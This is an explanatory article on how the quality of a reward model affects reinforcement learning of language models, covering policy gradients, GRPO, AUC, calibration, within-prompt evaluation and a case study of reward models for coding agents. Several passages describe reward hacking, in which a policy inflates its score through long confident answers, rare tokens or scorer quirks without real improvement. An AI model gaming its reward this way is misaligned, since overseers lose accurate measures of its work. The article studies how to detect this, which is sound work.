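# Reward-model quality and reinforcement learning outcomes: why a reward that separates right from wrong poorly can fail to improve a policy

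## How a reward model steers the training of a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then usually learns to imitate a set of example answers. Developers apply reinforcement learning after that. The model produces its own answers and receives a number, the reward, for each one. This approach is appealing because people can often recognise a good answer even when they could not easily write one or explain what makes it good.

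Training with a reward can improve a language model substantially. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a model whose accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in one training run. The developers rewarded it only for a correct final answer and the required format, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. But the reward is the training algorithm's only information about which answers are good. If the reward separates good answers from bad ones poorly, training can fail to improve the model or make it worse.

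### The policy and the training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer *y* to a prompt *x* gives the probability of the whole answer, written π(*y*|*x*). The model is therefore a distribution over answers, which researchers call a policy. If asked for 17 × 24 many times, it may give the correct answer, 408, in half its replies and various wrong numbers in the rest. Reinforcement learning shifts probability from some of these answers to others.

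*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop of four steps. The trainer samples a group of answers to one prompt from the current policy, scores each answer, compares each score with the rest of the group, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the better-scoring answers become more probable. The loop then repeats with the changed policy. For the model in the mathematics example, Guo and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step and ran 10,400 steps. People could not mark the resulting five million-plus answers, so a program has to score them.

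A reward model usually gives each answer a single score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that most implementations treat the whole answer as one action, and the simpler algorithms then apply the same credit or blame to every token in it. So if a solution reaches the right number despite a faulty step, that step gets the same credit as the sound ones.

### Where the scores come from

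The classic source is a reward model: a language model whose output layer the developers have replaced, so that it returns one number for a prompt and an answer instead of a next token. It learns from human comparisons. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had hired workers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, and used about 33,000 prompts. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, with a chosen answer *y*<sub>c</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>r</sub>. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that a person prefers the first answer:

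$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the two answers score the same, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a 3 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 3 on another. The loss measures how well the scores fit people's preferences, not whether the answers are correct. The workers who supplied Ouyang and colleagues with training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

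When answers are clearly right or wrong, developers can train a reward model directly on those labels. The model outputs a probability *p* that the answer is correct, and the loss is −log *p* for a correct answer and −log(1 − *p*) for an incorrect one. This training doesn't require pairs of answers to compare. Lambert calls this type an outcome reward model because the label depends only on the answer's final result. Process reward models, which Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) also describe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, score each step of a solution instead. One project can use several kinds of reward model. Guo and colleagues trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another language model, and one for safety on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

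The remaining source of reward is a verifier, a checker that marks an answer right or wrong, usually with a score of 1 or 0. It can compare the number in a designated box with the known solution to a mathematics problem, or run code against a set of test cases. Verifiers nearly eliminate bad rewards for short-answer arithmetic, but Rad and colleagues point out that unit tests check only some of the cases a program must handle. Some wrong programs pass, and some right answers fail because the checker does not recognise their form.

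Developers can assess any of these sources before training starts, for instance by measuring its AUC (the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one) or its calibration (whether answers scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time).

### From scores to an update

The trainer wants parameters θ that make the average score high. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

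The gradient of *J* is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the average score fastest. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and substituting this gives the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

The second factor is the direction that makes answer *y* more likely. Ordinary imitation training also follows such a direction for every example text, but here the reward weights each answer (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). The expectation is over the policy's own answers, so averaging over a sampled group estimates it. An answer that the policy never produces contributes nothing, however good it is.

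Raw scores make poor weights. Suppose a reward model gives every answer something between 7 and 8. All the weights are positive, so every sampled answer gets a push upward, the bad ones nearly as hard as the good ones. Probabilities must still sum to one, and which answers gain then depends heavily on which ones happened to turn up in the sample. The remedy is to subtract a baseline *b*, a typical score for that prompt. This does not bias the result, because the baseline's own contribution averages to zero:

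$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Subtracting the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces the noise in each estimate. The difference, *r* − *b*, is called the advantage and measures how much better an answer scored than the baseline. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

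The most convenient baseline is the mean score of the group. The proof does not strictly cover it, because the mean includes the score of the answer being judged. But Lambert shows that excluding each answer's own score from its baseline just multiplies the advantages by *K*/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of answers, so only the size of the step changes.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Guo and colleagues used, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

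$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the score of answer *i*, *r̄* is the group's mean score and *s*<sub>r</sub> is the standard deviation. The division puts every prompt's scores on a common scale, but it has side effects when the spread of the raw scores is tiny. The update moves the parameters along the average of *A*<sub>i</sub> ∇log π(*y*<sub>i</sub>|*x*).

Many developers also subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. But many developers who train with verifiers now leave it out.

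### Four answers, two of them correct

In the earlier 17 × 24 example, suppose the policy can give only four answers, each with a probability of 25%. A and B both reach 408, by different routes. C ends at 398 and D at 418. The sample contains one of each, and a perfect verifier scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. Every score lies 0.5 from the mean of 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

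| Answer | Correct? | Perfect score | Advantage | Score with B and C swapped | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | yes | 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | no | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| D | no | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each answer, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. One update adds 0.1 times the answer's advantage to its number. With the perfect scores, this update raises A and B from 25% to about 27.5% each and lowers C and D to about 22.5% each, so the chance of a correct answer rises from 50% to about 55%.

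If the scores of B and C are swapped, the mean, the standard deviation and the size of the update stay the same. But C, which is wrong, now gains exactly as much probability as A, while B, which is right, loses probability. The chance of a correct answer stays at 50%, so the policy is no better at multiplication. The formula cannot detect the error because correctness enters it only through the scores.

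A real language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, rather than a separate number for each. An update that makes C more likely therefore tends to make similar answers more likely too, including answers with the same mistake to other prompts.

### When the score and the goal come apart

The true reward is the score that would measure exactly what the trainer wants. The proxy reward is the imperfect score, from a reward model or a verifier, that training maximises. The trainer raises the expected proxy reward and hopes that the true reward will rise too, a working assumption that *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly.

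Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy reward through answers that don't improve the true reward, or that lower it. This can happen without any intent to cheat. Among thousands of sampled answers, a few score higher than they deserve. Each gets a positive advantage, so the next sample contains more like them, and the loop repeats. Lambert gives two examples: long, confident-sounding replies that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that raise the score through some quirk of the reward model. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward may earn an equally high proxy reward on new prompts, because the flaw is in the proxy itself.

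Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks when they trained DeepSeek-R1, because they wanted to avoid reward hacking. In the last stage of training, they used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that using them for more steps could lead to the same problem.

Besides reward hacking, training can also fail because the reward model scores answers too similarly. If it gives all four answers 0.7, every score equals the mean and no answer becomes more likely. Razin and colleagues prove that training with the plain policy gradient is very slow when scores hardly vary across the answers a policy is likely to give, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

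A reward may also push the policy in no consistent direction. If a checker accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, most groups still contain both accepted and rejected answers, so training still changes the policy, as it did after the swap of B and C, but the changes do not add up to an improvement. In the mathematical model of Rad and colleagues, this is the neutral case, in which the policy drifts.

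The third failure is a reward that pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 for the same four answers would cut the chance of a correct one from 50% to 45% in a single update. Rad and colleagues call this anti-learning when it is sustained. Reward hacking is another example, since a reward model can rank most answers correctly and still favour one bad habit, such as writing overly long answers. This failure is the hardest to notice during training because the average proxy reward rises as it would in a successful run.

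## Measuring how well a reward separates correct from incorrect answers

To check whether a reward is working, developers need answers labelled right or wrong without using the reward, for example with an answer key. The average proxy reward isn't enough, because it rises in both good and bad runs. With the labelled answers, developers can draw two histograms of the reward's scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. A useful reward scores most correct answers higher than most incorrect ones. Where the histograms overlap, a correct answer and an incorrect one can get the same score.

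*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) plots such histograms for reward models that judge whether a coding agent (a language model that works on software over many steps) has fixed a bug. The two histograms were further apart for reward models trained on more data. Several measures can summarise this separation, and the same reward can score well on one and badly on another.

### The gap between the means

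The simplest summary is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, in units of their spread. Psychologists call it d′ ("d-prime") and use it to study how well people tell a signal from background noise:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{incorrect}}}{s}$$

Each μ is the mean score of a class, and *s* is the standard deviation of scores within a class, assumed to be the same for both. If correct answers average 3 points and incorrect ones 1 point, with a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 2. With the same two-point gap and a standard deviation of 10, d′ is only 0.2, and the histograms overlap almost completely.

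The difference between a reward's average scores for correct and incorrect answers can be statistically significant even when the two sets of scores overlap a lot. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) reports a t-statistic of 87.43 for this difference. A value that large rules out chance, but the t-statistic also grows with the square root of the sample size. With classes of equal size, the same value could come from a d′ of 2 on about 3,800 answers per class, or from a d′ of 1 on about 15,000.

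Because d′ depends only on the means and spread of the scores, it measures the extremes poorly. In a large sample, a few wrong answers with very high scores barely change d′, but a policy can learn to produce more of them.

### The chance of ranking a pair correctly

AUC needs no assumption about the shape of the histograms. Draw one correct answer *y*<sub>+</sub> and one incorrect answer *y*<sub>−</sub> at random, and give half credit for a tie:

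$$\text{AUC} = P\big(r(y_+) > r(y_-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(r(y_+) = r(y_-)\big)$$

An AUC of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, incorrect answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

If both histograms are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide, d′ determines the AUC. Measure the scores in units of their common standard deviation. The difference between a random correct score and a random incorrect score is then also normal, with mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2. AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

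$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. A d′ of 0.2 gives an AUC of 0.56, little better than chance, and a d′ of 2 gives 0.92. Between these, a d′ of 0.752 gives 0.702, as Irwin and Hautus (2015) calculate in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*.

Unequal spreads change the AUC. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives the general formula, Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), for incorrect scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and correct scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If μ is 2, the AUC is again 0.92 when σ is 1, but it drops to 0.74 when σ is 3.

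AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Rescaling a reward from the range 0–1 to 0.70–0.71 therefore leaves AUC unchanged, although a reward that hardly varies can make training very slow.

### Accepting and rejecting at a threshold

A verifier gives a verdict instead of a graded score, and developers can turn any score into a verdict by accepting the answers above some threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that pass. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers that pass. Youden's J, which the statistician William Youden proposed for diagnostic tests in 1950, is the difference:

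$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect checker has a J of 1. A checker that accepts every answer has a true positive rate of 100% but a J of 0, because it accepts all the wrong answers too. J is negative if wrong answers pass more often than right ones. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the policy learns when J is positive and gets worse when J is negative.

If the scores are normally distributed with a d′ of 2 and the threshold is midway between the means, 84% of correct answers and 16% of incorrect ones pass, so J is 0.68. With a d′ of 0.2, 54% of correct answers and 46% of incorrect ones pass, so J is 0.08.

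Moving the threshold can change J a great deal. *Ready to ROC?* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken, 2025) uses an invented experiment in which people rate, from 1 to 6, how sure they are that a detail appeared in a video. If only the top rating counts as a "yes", the sober group accepts 10% of the real details and 5% of the false ones, so J is 0.05. If the top four ratings count, the group accepts 85% and 40%, so J is 0.45, even though its memory is the same in both cases.

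The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUC is the area under this curve, and J is the curve's height above the diagonal line of random guessing. Two rewards with the same AUC can have curves that cross, so that one is better at strict thresholds and the other at lenient ones. Riesthuis and colleagues therefore advise looking at the curves before comparing the areas.

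For a checker that outputs only 1 or 0, AUC equals (1 + J)/2 because ties get half credit. The normal scores with a d′ of 2 had an AUC of 0.92, but turning them into verdicts at the midway threshold lowers it to 0.84, because this removes the difference between a narrow pass and a clear one.

A single J also averages over easy and hard problems. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared 15 verifier models in three domains and found that they recognised correct answers more reliably on easier problems, but that their rate of rejecting wrong answers did not vary systematically with difficulty. An overall J can therefore overstate how well such a verifier separates correct from incorrect answers on hard problems.

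### Accuracy on a preference benchmark

Published scores for reward models usually come from benchmarks of paired answers. The best-known early one is RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Each item is a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model gets the item right if it scores the better answer higher. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of items it gets right, and guessing would give 50%. The top model scored 89.0% overall, 96.9% on ordinary chat and 76.8% on a harder chat section with trick questions.

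Both answers in a pair reply to the same prompt, so a reward model can't do well by recognising easy prompts. However, a pair counts as correct whether the better answer scores higher by 0.001 or by 10. The answers come from curated collections and from other models, not from the policy that the reward model will later train. One chat subset pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. The mathematics subset pairs reference solutions with a language model's mistakes, so a reward model might get some of those pairs right by recognising the style of the reference. A policy's answers to the same prompt are usually much more alike than the answers in these pairs.

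### Calibration

Calibration matters when a score is supposed to be a probability. To compute the expected calibration error, sort *N* answers into *M* bins by score, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin, compare the average score with the share of answers that are correct, and weight the gap by the number of answers in the bin, *n*<sub>m</sub>:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share correct}_m - \text{average score}_m\,\big|$$

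If the answers in one bin have an average score of 0.9 but only 60% of them are correct, the gap in that bin is 0.3. If that bin holds half of all the answers and the other bins have no gap, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15.

Calibration can worsen while ranking barely changes. Shum and colleagues varied the mix of successful and failed attempts in a reward model's training data. With two successes for every failure, the model had an AUC of 0.805 and an ECE of 0.080. With one success for every eight failures, the AUC fell slightly to 0.778, but the ECE more than quadrupled to 0.349.

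A reward can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without separating correct answers from incorrect ones. If half of all answers are correct, a reward that gives every answer 0.5 has an ECE of zero. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. ECE makes no sense for the raw scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model, which have no absolute meaning.

### Easy prompts, hard prompts and the wrong comparison

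Suppose a policy gives ten answers to an easy prompt and ten to a hard one. On the easy prompt, nine answers are correct, and the reward gives all ten a score of 0.9. On the hard prompt, one answer is correct, and the reward gives all ten a score of 0.1.

Pooling the answers gives ten correct and ten incorrect ones, which make 100 correct–incorrect pairs:

- In 81 pairs, a correct answer to the easy prompt (0.9) beats an incorrect answer to the hard one (0.1).
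- In 18 pairs, both answers belong to the same prompt and tie, for 9 points of credit.
- In 1 pair, the correct answer to the hard prompt (0.1) loses to the incorrect answer to the easy one (0.9).

The pooled AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. The ECE is zero, because 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right and 10% of those scored 0.1 are right. The pooled d′ is about 2.7, and a threshold of 0.5 gives a J of 0.8.

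But a policy trained with group normalisation would learn nothing from this reward, because every score equals its group's mean. The standard deviation is also zero, so the advantage formula is undefined, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the advantages to zero in this case. Within-prompt AUC, which compares only answers to the same prompt, detects the problem because every pair is a tie and the AUC is therefore 0.5.

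The opposite case is just as possible. Imagine a second reward that scores correct answers slightly above incorrect ones on each prompt, but gives the hard prompt much higher scores overall:

| | Reward that tracks only difficulty | Reward that ranks answers within each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt: score if correct / incorrect | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Hard prompt: score if correct / incorrect | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.8 |
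| Pooled AUC | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| ECE (one bin per score) | 0 | 0.73 |
| Within-prompt AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Easy prompt: advantage if correct / incorrect | 0 / 0 | +0.33 / −3 |
| Hard prompt: advantage if correct / incorrect | 0 / 0 | +3 / −0.33 |

The second reward scores very poorly on the pooled measures, yet it produces exactly the same advantages as a perfect verifier. The measure therefore has to compare the same answers that training compares. *GRRM* (2026) points out that GRPO compares answers within one group. Calibration and pooled measures matter when a developer applies one threshold to every prompt.

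Real data sets can hide the problem even better than the two-prompt example. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into two parts:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers belong to the same prompt. In the example, λ was 0.18. If each of *K* prompts has the same number of answers, λ is at most 1/*K*, so it is close to zero in a test with many prompts. Shum and colleagues computed their AUC across 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks, so at most 0.2% of the pairs compared two attempts at the same task. Their AUC of 0.805 may therefore partly reflect the reward model's ability to recognise easy tasks.

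Predictors of whether a model's answer will be correct can also have a much higher AUC when answers to different questions are pooled than when answers to the same question are compared. Their AUC is calculated the same way as a reward's. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.799 for a measure of a model's certainty about its own tokens, but 0.583 for answers to the same question. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor given each task's difficulty but no information about the attempt reached 0.945 pooled and exactly 0.5 within tasks. Bulut reconstructed a published predictor that uses a model's internal state after only four tokens, and its AUC was 0.849 pooled and 0.496 within problems.

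*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can even reverse the ranking of two methods. Pooling therefore isn't safe for choosing between rewards either.

Some reward models do pass the stricter test. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) computed a separate AUC for each group that contained both correct and incorrect answers. The median was 0.92, and about 80% of groups were above 0.7. The mean was only 0.79, because the reward model ranked answers badly in a minority of groups. Those groups would not be visible in a single average, and training on them could push the policy toward incorrect answers.

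### Why the answers must come from the current policy

The policy gradient averages over the policy's own answers, so a reward's accuracy on other answers is of little use for predicting the next update. For example, a reward might separate expert solutions from nonsense very well but be useless for training a policy that produces neither.

Another weakness of learned reward models is that they are fitted to training answers that often come from the policy before reinforcement learning. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the best fit to those answers is generally not the best fit to the answers the policy gives after it has changed, even with unlimited training data. In *PITA*, Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) plotted separate score histograms for familiar and unfamiliar data and found reward training brittle. In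 their tests, steering Llama 3 8B with a learned reward on school mathematics problems gave 67.2% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for the model alone and 78.4% for a version of the method that had the true labels.

A reward doesn't always deteriorate during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked all 25,600 answers from a training run against an answer key that the reward did not use. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. This is evidence that the policy did not learn to inflate its reward (reward hacking), but the average doesn't measure how well the reward ranked the answers in each group.

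The measures can also fall when the reward hasn't changed. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied policies that had to satisfy two conditions at once. On school mathematics problems, an answer had to be both correct and boxed. They tested how well a model that scored only the boxing separated successful answers from unsuccessful ones. As training raised the success rate from 30% to 65%, this model's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51.

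The format model's AUC fell because the mix of failures changed. Let *q* be the share of failed answers that are properly boxed. A perfect format checker scores every successful answer above the unboxed failures and level with the boxed ones, so its AUC is (1 − *q*) + *q*/2 = 1 − *q*/2. Before training, *q* was 0.16, which gives an AUC of 0.92. After training, the policy boxed nearly all its answers, so *q* was 0.96 and even a perfect checker would have an AUC of only 0.52. When successful answers were compared only with unboxed ones, the real format model still had an AUC above 0.99.

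A developer who saw only the overall drop might replace a good checker. The low figure is still accurate about training, because a policy that already formats almost everything correctly can learn very little from a format check. But Cieślak and Łubiński found the same drop in a case where the policy had learned to exploit its scorer. To tell these cases apart, developers have to measure the reward separately on each kind of failure.

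### A short procedure

A developer can run the following check before training and repeat it as the policy changes.

1. **Sample.** Draw a group of answers to each of a few hundred training prompts from the current policy, with the same settings as in training.
2. **Label.** Mark every answer right or wrong with something other than the reward, such as an answer key, a separate set of tests or a human expert. Note how many groups are entirely right or entirely wrong. They have no correct–incorrect pairs to rank, and in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* they made up 57% of all groups.
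3. **Compute within-prompt AUC.** In each mixed group, count the pairs that the reward ranks correctly, with half credit for ties. Average over the groups, and look at the worst ones separately. Answers to the same prompt are not independent, so a confidence interval should come from resampling whole prompts. There is no universal pass mark.
4. **Compute J and the spread.** For a verifier, or a score with a threshold, calculate J separately for easy and hard prompts. For a graded score, calculate the standard deviation within each group and count the groups where it is zero or close to it.
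5. **Read the highest-scored wrong answers.** *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking answers that combine an unusually high reward with weak independent support. Look for a feature that these answers share, such as a stock phrase, because training may reinforce it.

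## Reward models that test alike and train differently

Developers usually compare reward models by best-of-n selection instead of training a policy with each one. They sample *n* answers to each task, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and count how often it is correct. This takes less compute because the policy isn't trained. Shum and colleagues started with this test when they built reward models for coding agents, and found that a reward model can do well on it and still ruin training.

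### Equal at selection, opposite in training

The reward models take as input the whole record of an agent's attempt to fix a bug, which can run to 100 rounds of commands and outputs, and predict a single token, YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. The training labels came from tests that fail on the original code and should pass on a working fix.

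Two early reward models, A and B, were about equally good at selecting among 32 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Selecting with A raised the share of solved problems by 4.7 percentage points and selecting with B raised it by 4.5, a difference of about one problem. But when Shum and colleagues used each model as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy improved smoothly with A, while training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

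The two models differed on other measures. A's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was a third of B's. On eight randomly chosen tasks, A gave successful attempts high scores and failed ones low scores. B gave some successes low scores and some failures high ones, so no threshold would have separated successes from failures.

### Selection uses one score and training uses all of them

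Suppose a policy gives eight equally likely answers to a prompt, four correct (C) and four wrong (W), and a reward model scores them from 8 down to 1. The table shows three possible orders and the result for each after one update like that in the 17 × 24 example, with group-normalised advantages and a step of 0.1.

| Order, highest score first | Answer selected | Within-prompt AUC | Chance of a correct answer after one update |
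|---|---|---|---|
| C C C C W W W W | correct | 1 | 54% |
| C W W W W C C C | correct | 0.25 | 48% |
| W C C C C W W W | wrong | 0.75 | 52% |

With the order C W W W W C C C, selection works perfectly because it uses only the top answer, but training uses all eight. The top answer gets an advantage of +1.53, while the other three correct answers get −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53, so together the correct answers lose probability. With the order W C C C C W W W, selection fails but the update helps on balance, although the wrong answer at the top gains more than any other.

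Training also keeps changing the answers that the reward model has to score, while best-of-n selection only ever scores answers from a fixed policy.

A good AUC doesn't guarantee good selection either. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, a coding model from Alibaba, an older reward model, the SWE-Gym Verifier, had an AUC of 0.776, close to the 0.783 of SWE-RM, the final model that Shum and colleagues built. But selecting attempts with SWE-RM solved 62.0% of tasks, while selecting with the SWE-Gym Verifier solved 51.2%, slightly less than the 51.6% solved by a single attempt. One likely reason is that the older model reads at most 32,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues tried that limit on their own reward model, only 12.5% of attempts fit.

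### How the training data changed the scores

A and B each learned from 20,000 attempts, but the attempts differed in three ways:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes to failures | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Who made the attempts | a mix of models | Claude Sonnet 4 only |
| Source of the tasks | several collections | SWE-rebench only |

Shum and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. Here are the results for the ratio of successes to failures, with the total amount of data held constant. The reward models scored attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a stronger coding model:

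| Successes to failures | AUC | ECE | Tasks solved by selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

A developer who looked only at selection would pick model B's 1:4 ratio, even though its calibration error is 2.5 times that of the 2:1 ratio.

Training on attempts from several models improved ranking. On Qwen3-Coder-Max, the mixture gave an AUC of 0.751, compared with 0.728 for attempts by Claude alone and 0.727 for the coding model's own attempts. Selection results again favored different training data, with 71.0% of tasks solved using the model's own attempts and 70.2% using the mixture. Mixing task collections had a smaller effect on AUC, which was slightly higher for SWE-rebench alone (0.774) than for a mixture of three collections (0.766).

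These single changes add up to a loss of about 0.03 in AUC, but the gap between A and B was 0.095. Moving from 2:1 to 1:4 lowers AUC by 0.013, moving from mixed attempts to Claude's lowers it by 0.023, and dropping the extra collections raises it by 0.008. The changes may lower AUC more in combination than they do separately, or chance differences in training the two reward models may explain some of the gap.

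The amount of data had the clearest effect on calibration. A reward model trained on 500 attempts had an expected calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of a model trained on 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 training attempts, selection could get worse as the number of candidates grew, because a single failed attempt with an inflated score can be chosen over a successful one. Selection improved little beyond 25,000 training attempts.

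### Results with the final model

SWE-RM learned from about 100,000 attempts. Shum and colleagues trained a policy with 30 billion parameters, sampling 16 attempts at each task, and added the reward model's score *s*, between 0 and 1, to the result of the tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent does not finish} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

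Under this hybrid reward, a failed attempt can never outscore one that passes. The reward model mainly ranks attempts with the same test result, which would be tied if tests were the only reward.

The policy trained with the hybrid reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and the policy trained on tests alone solved 51.8%. Using only SWE-RM's score gave faster progress at first but a weaker finish. A fourth run used a deliberately poor reward model, trained on 5,000 attempts by Claude at a ratio of 1:2. It was comparable at selection, but its AUC was lower and its calibration worse. Shum and colleagues also tested the four policies on other benchmarks (figures in per cent):

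| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests plus SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The policy trained with the poor reward model scored between a third and a half lower than the one trained with SWE-RM alone. The table has no row for the policy before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the poor reward model made the policy worse or just failed to improve it.

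### Ranking or calibration?

Shum and colleagues conclude that both AUC and calibration matter for training. Their experiments can't separate their effects, because B and the poorly calibrated model had worse AUC and worse calibration than the models they were compared with. No run used a reward model with good AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse.

Poor calibration may not have done most of the harm, because the training algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), normalises scores within each group, as GRPO does. A badly calibrated reward can therefore give the same advantages as a perfect verifier, as in the earlier two-prompt example. Shum and colleagues' formal argument for calibration concerns the plain policy gradient, without this normalisation. Calibration errors can still affect the policy if they differ between attempts at the same task, but many such errors also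 change how those attempts are ranked.

The AUC evidence also has a weakness, because Shum and colleagues pooled attempts at all the tasks. Some of the 0.095 gap may just reflect that A's scores track task difficulty more closely than B's. The plots of A's and B's scores do compare attempts at the same task, but they cover only eight tasks and show attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, not by the smaller model that was trained with reinforcement learning.

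The paper reports no repeated training runs. Each benchmark score also comes from only one attempt per task, so a score near 50% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Chance alone could therefore produce a three-point difference, although the hybrid reward also came first on the four other benchmarks, which is some evidence that its lead is real. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the poor reward model's results, which were far lower on all four.

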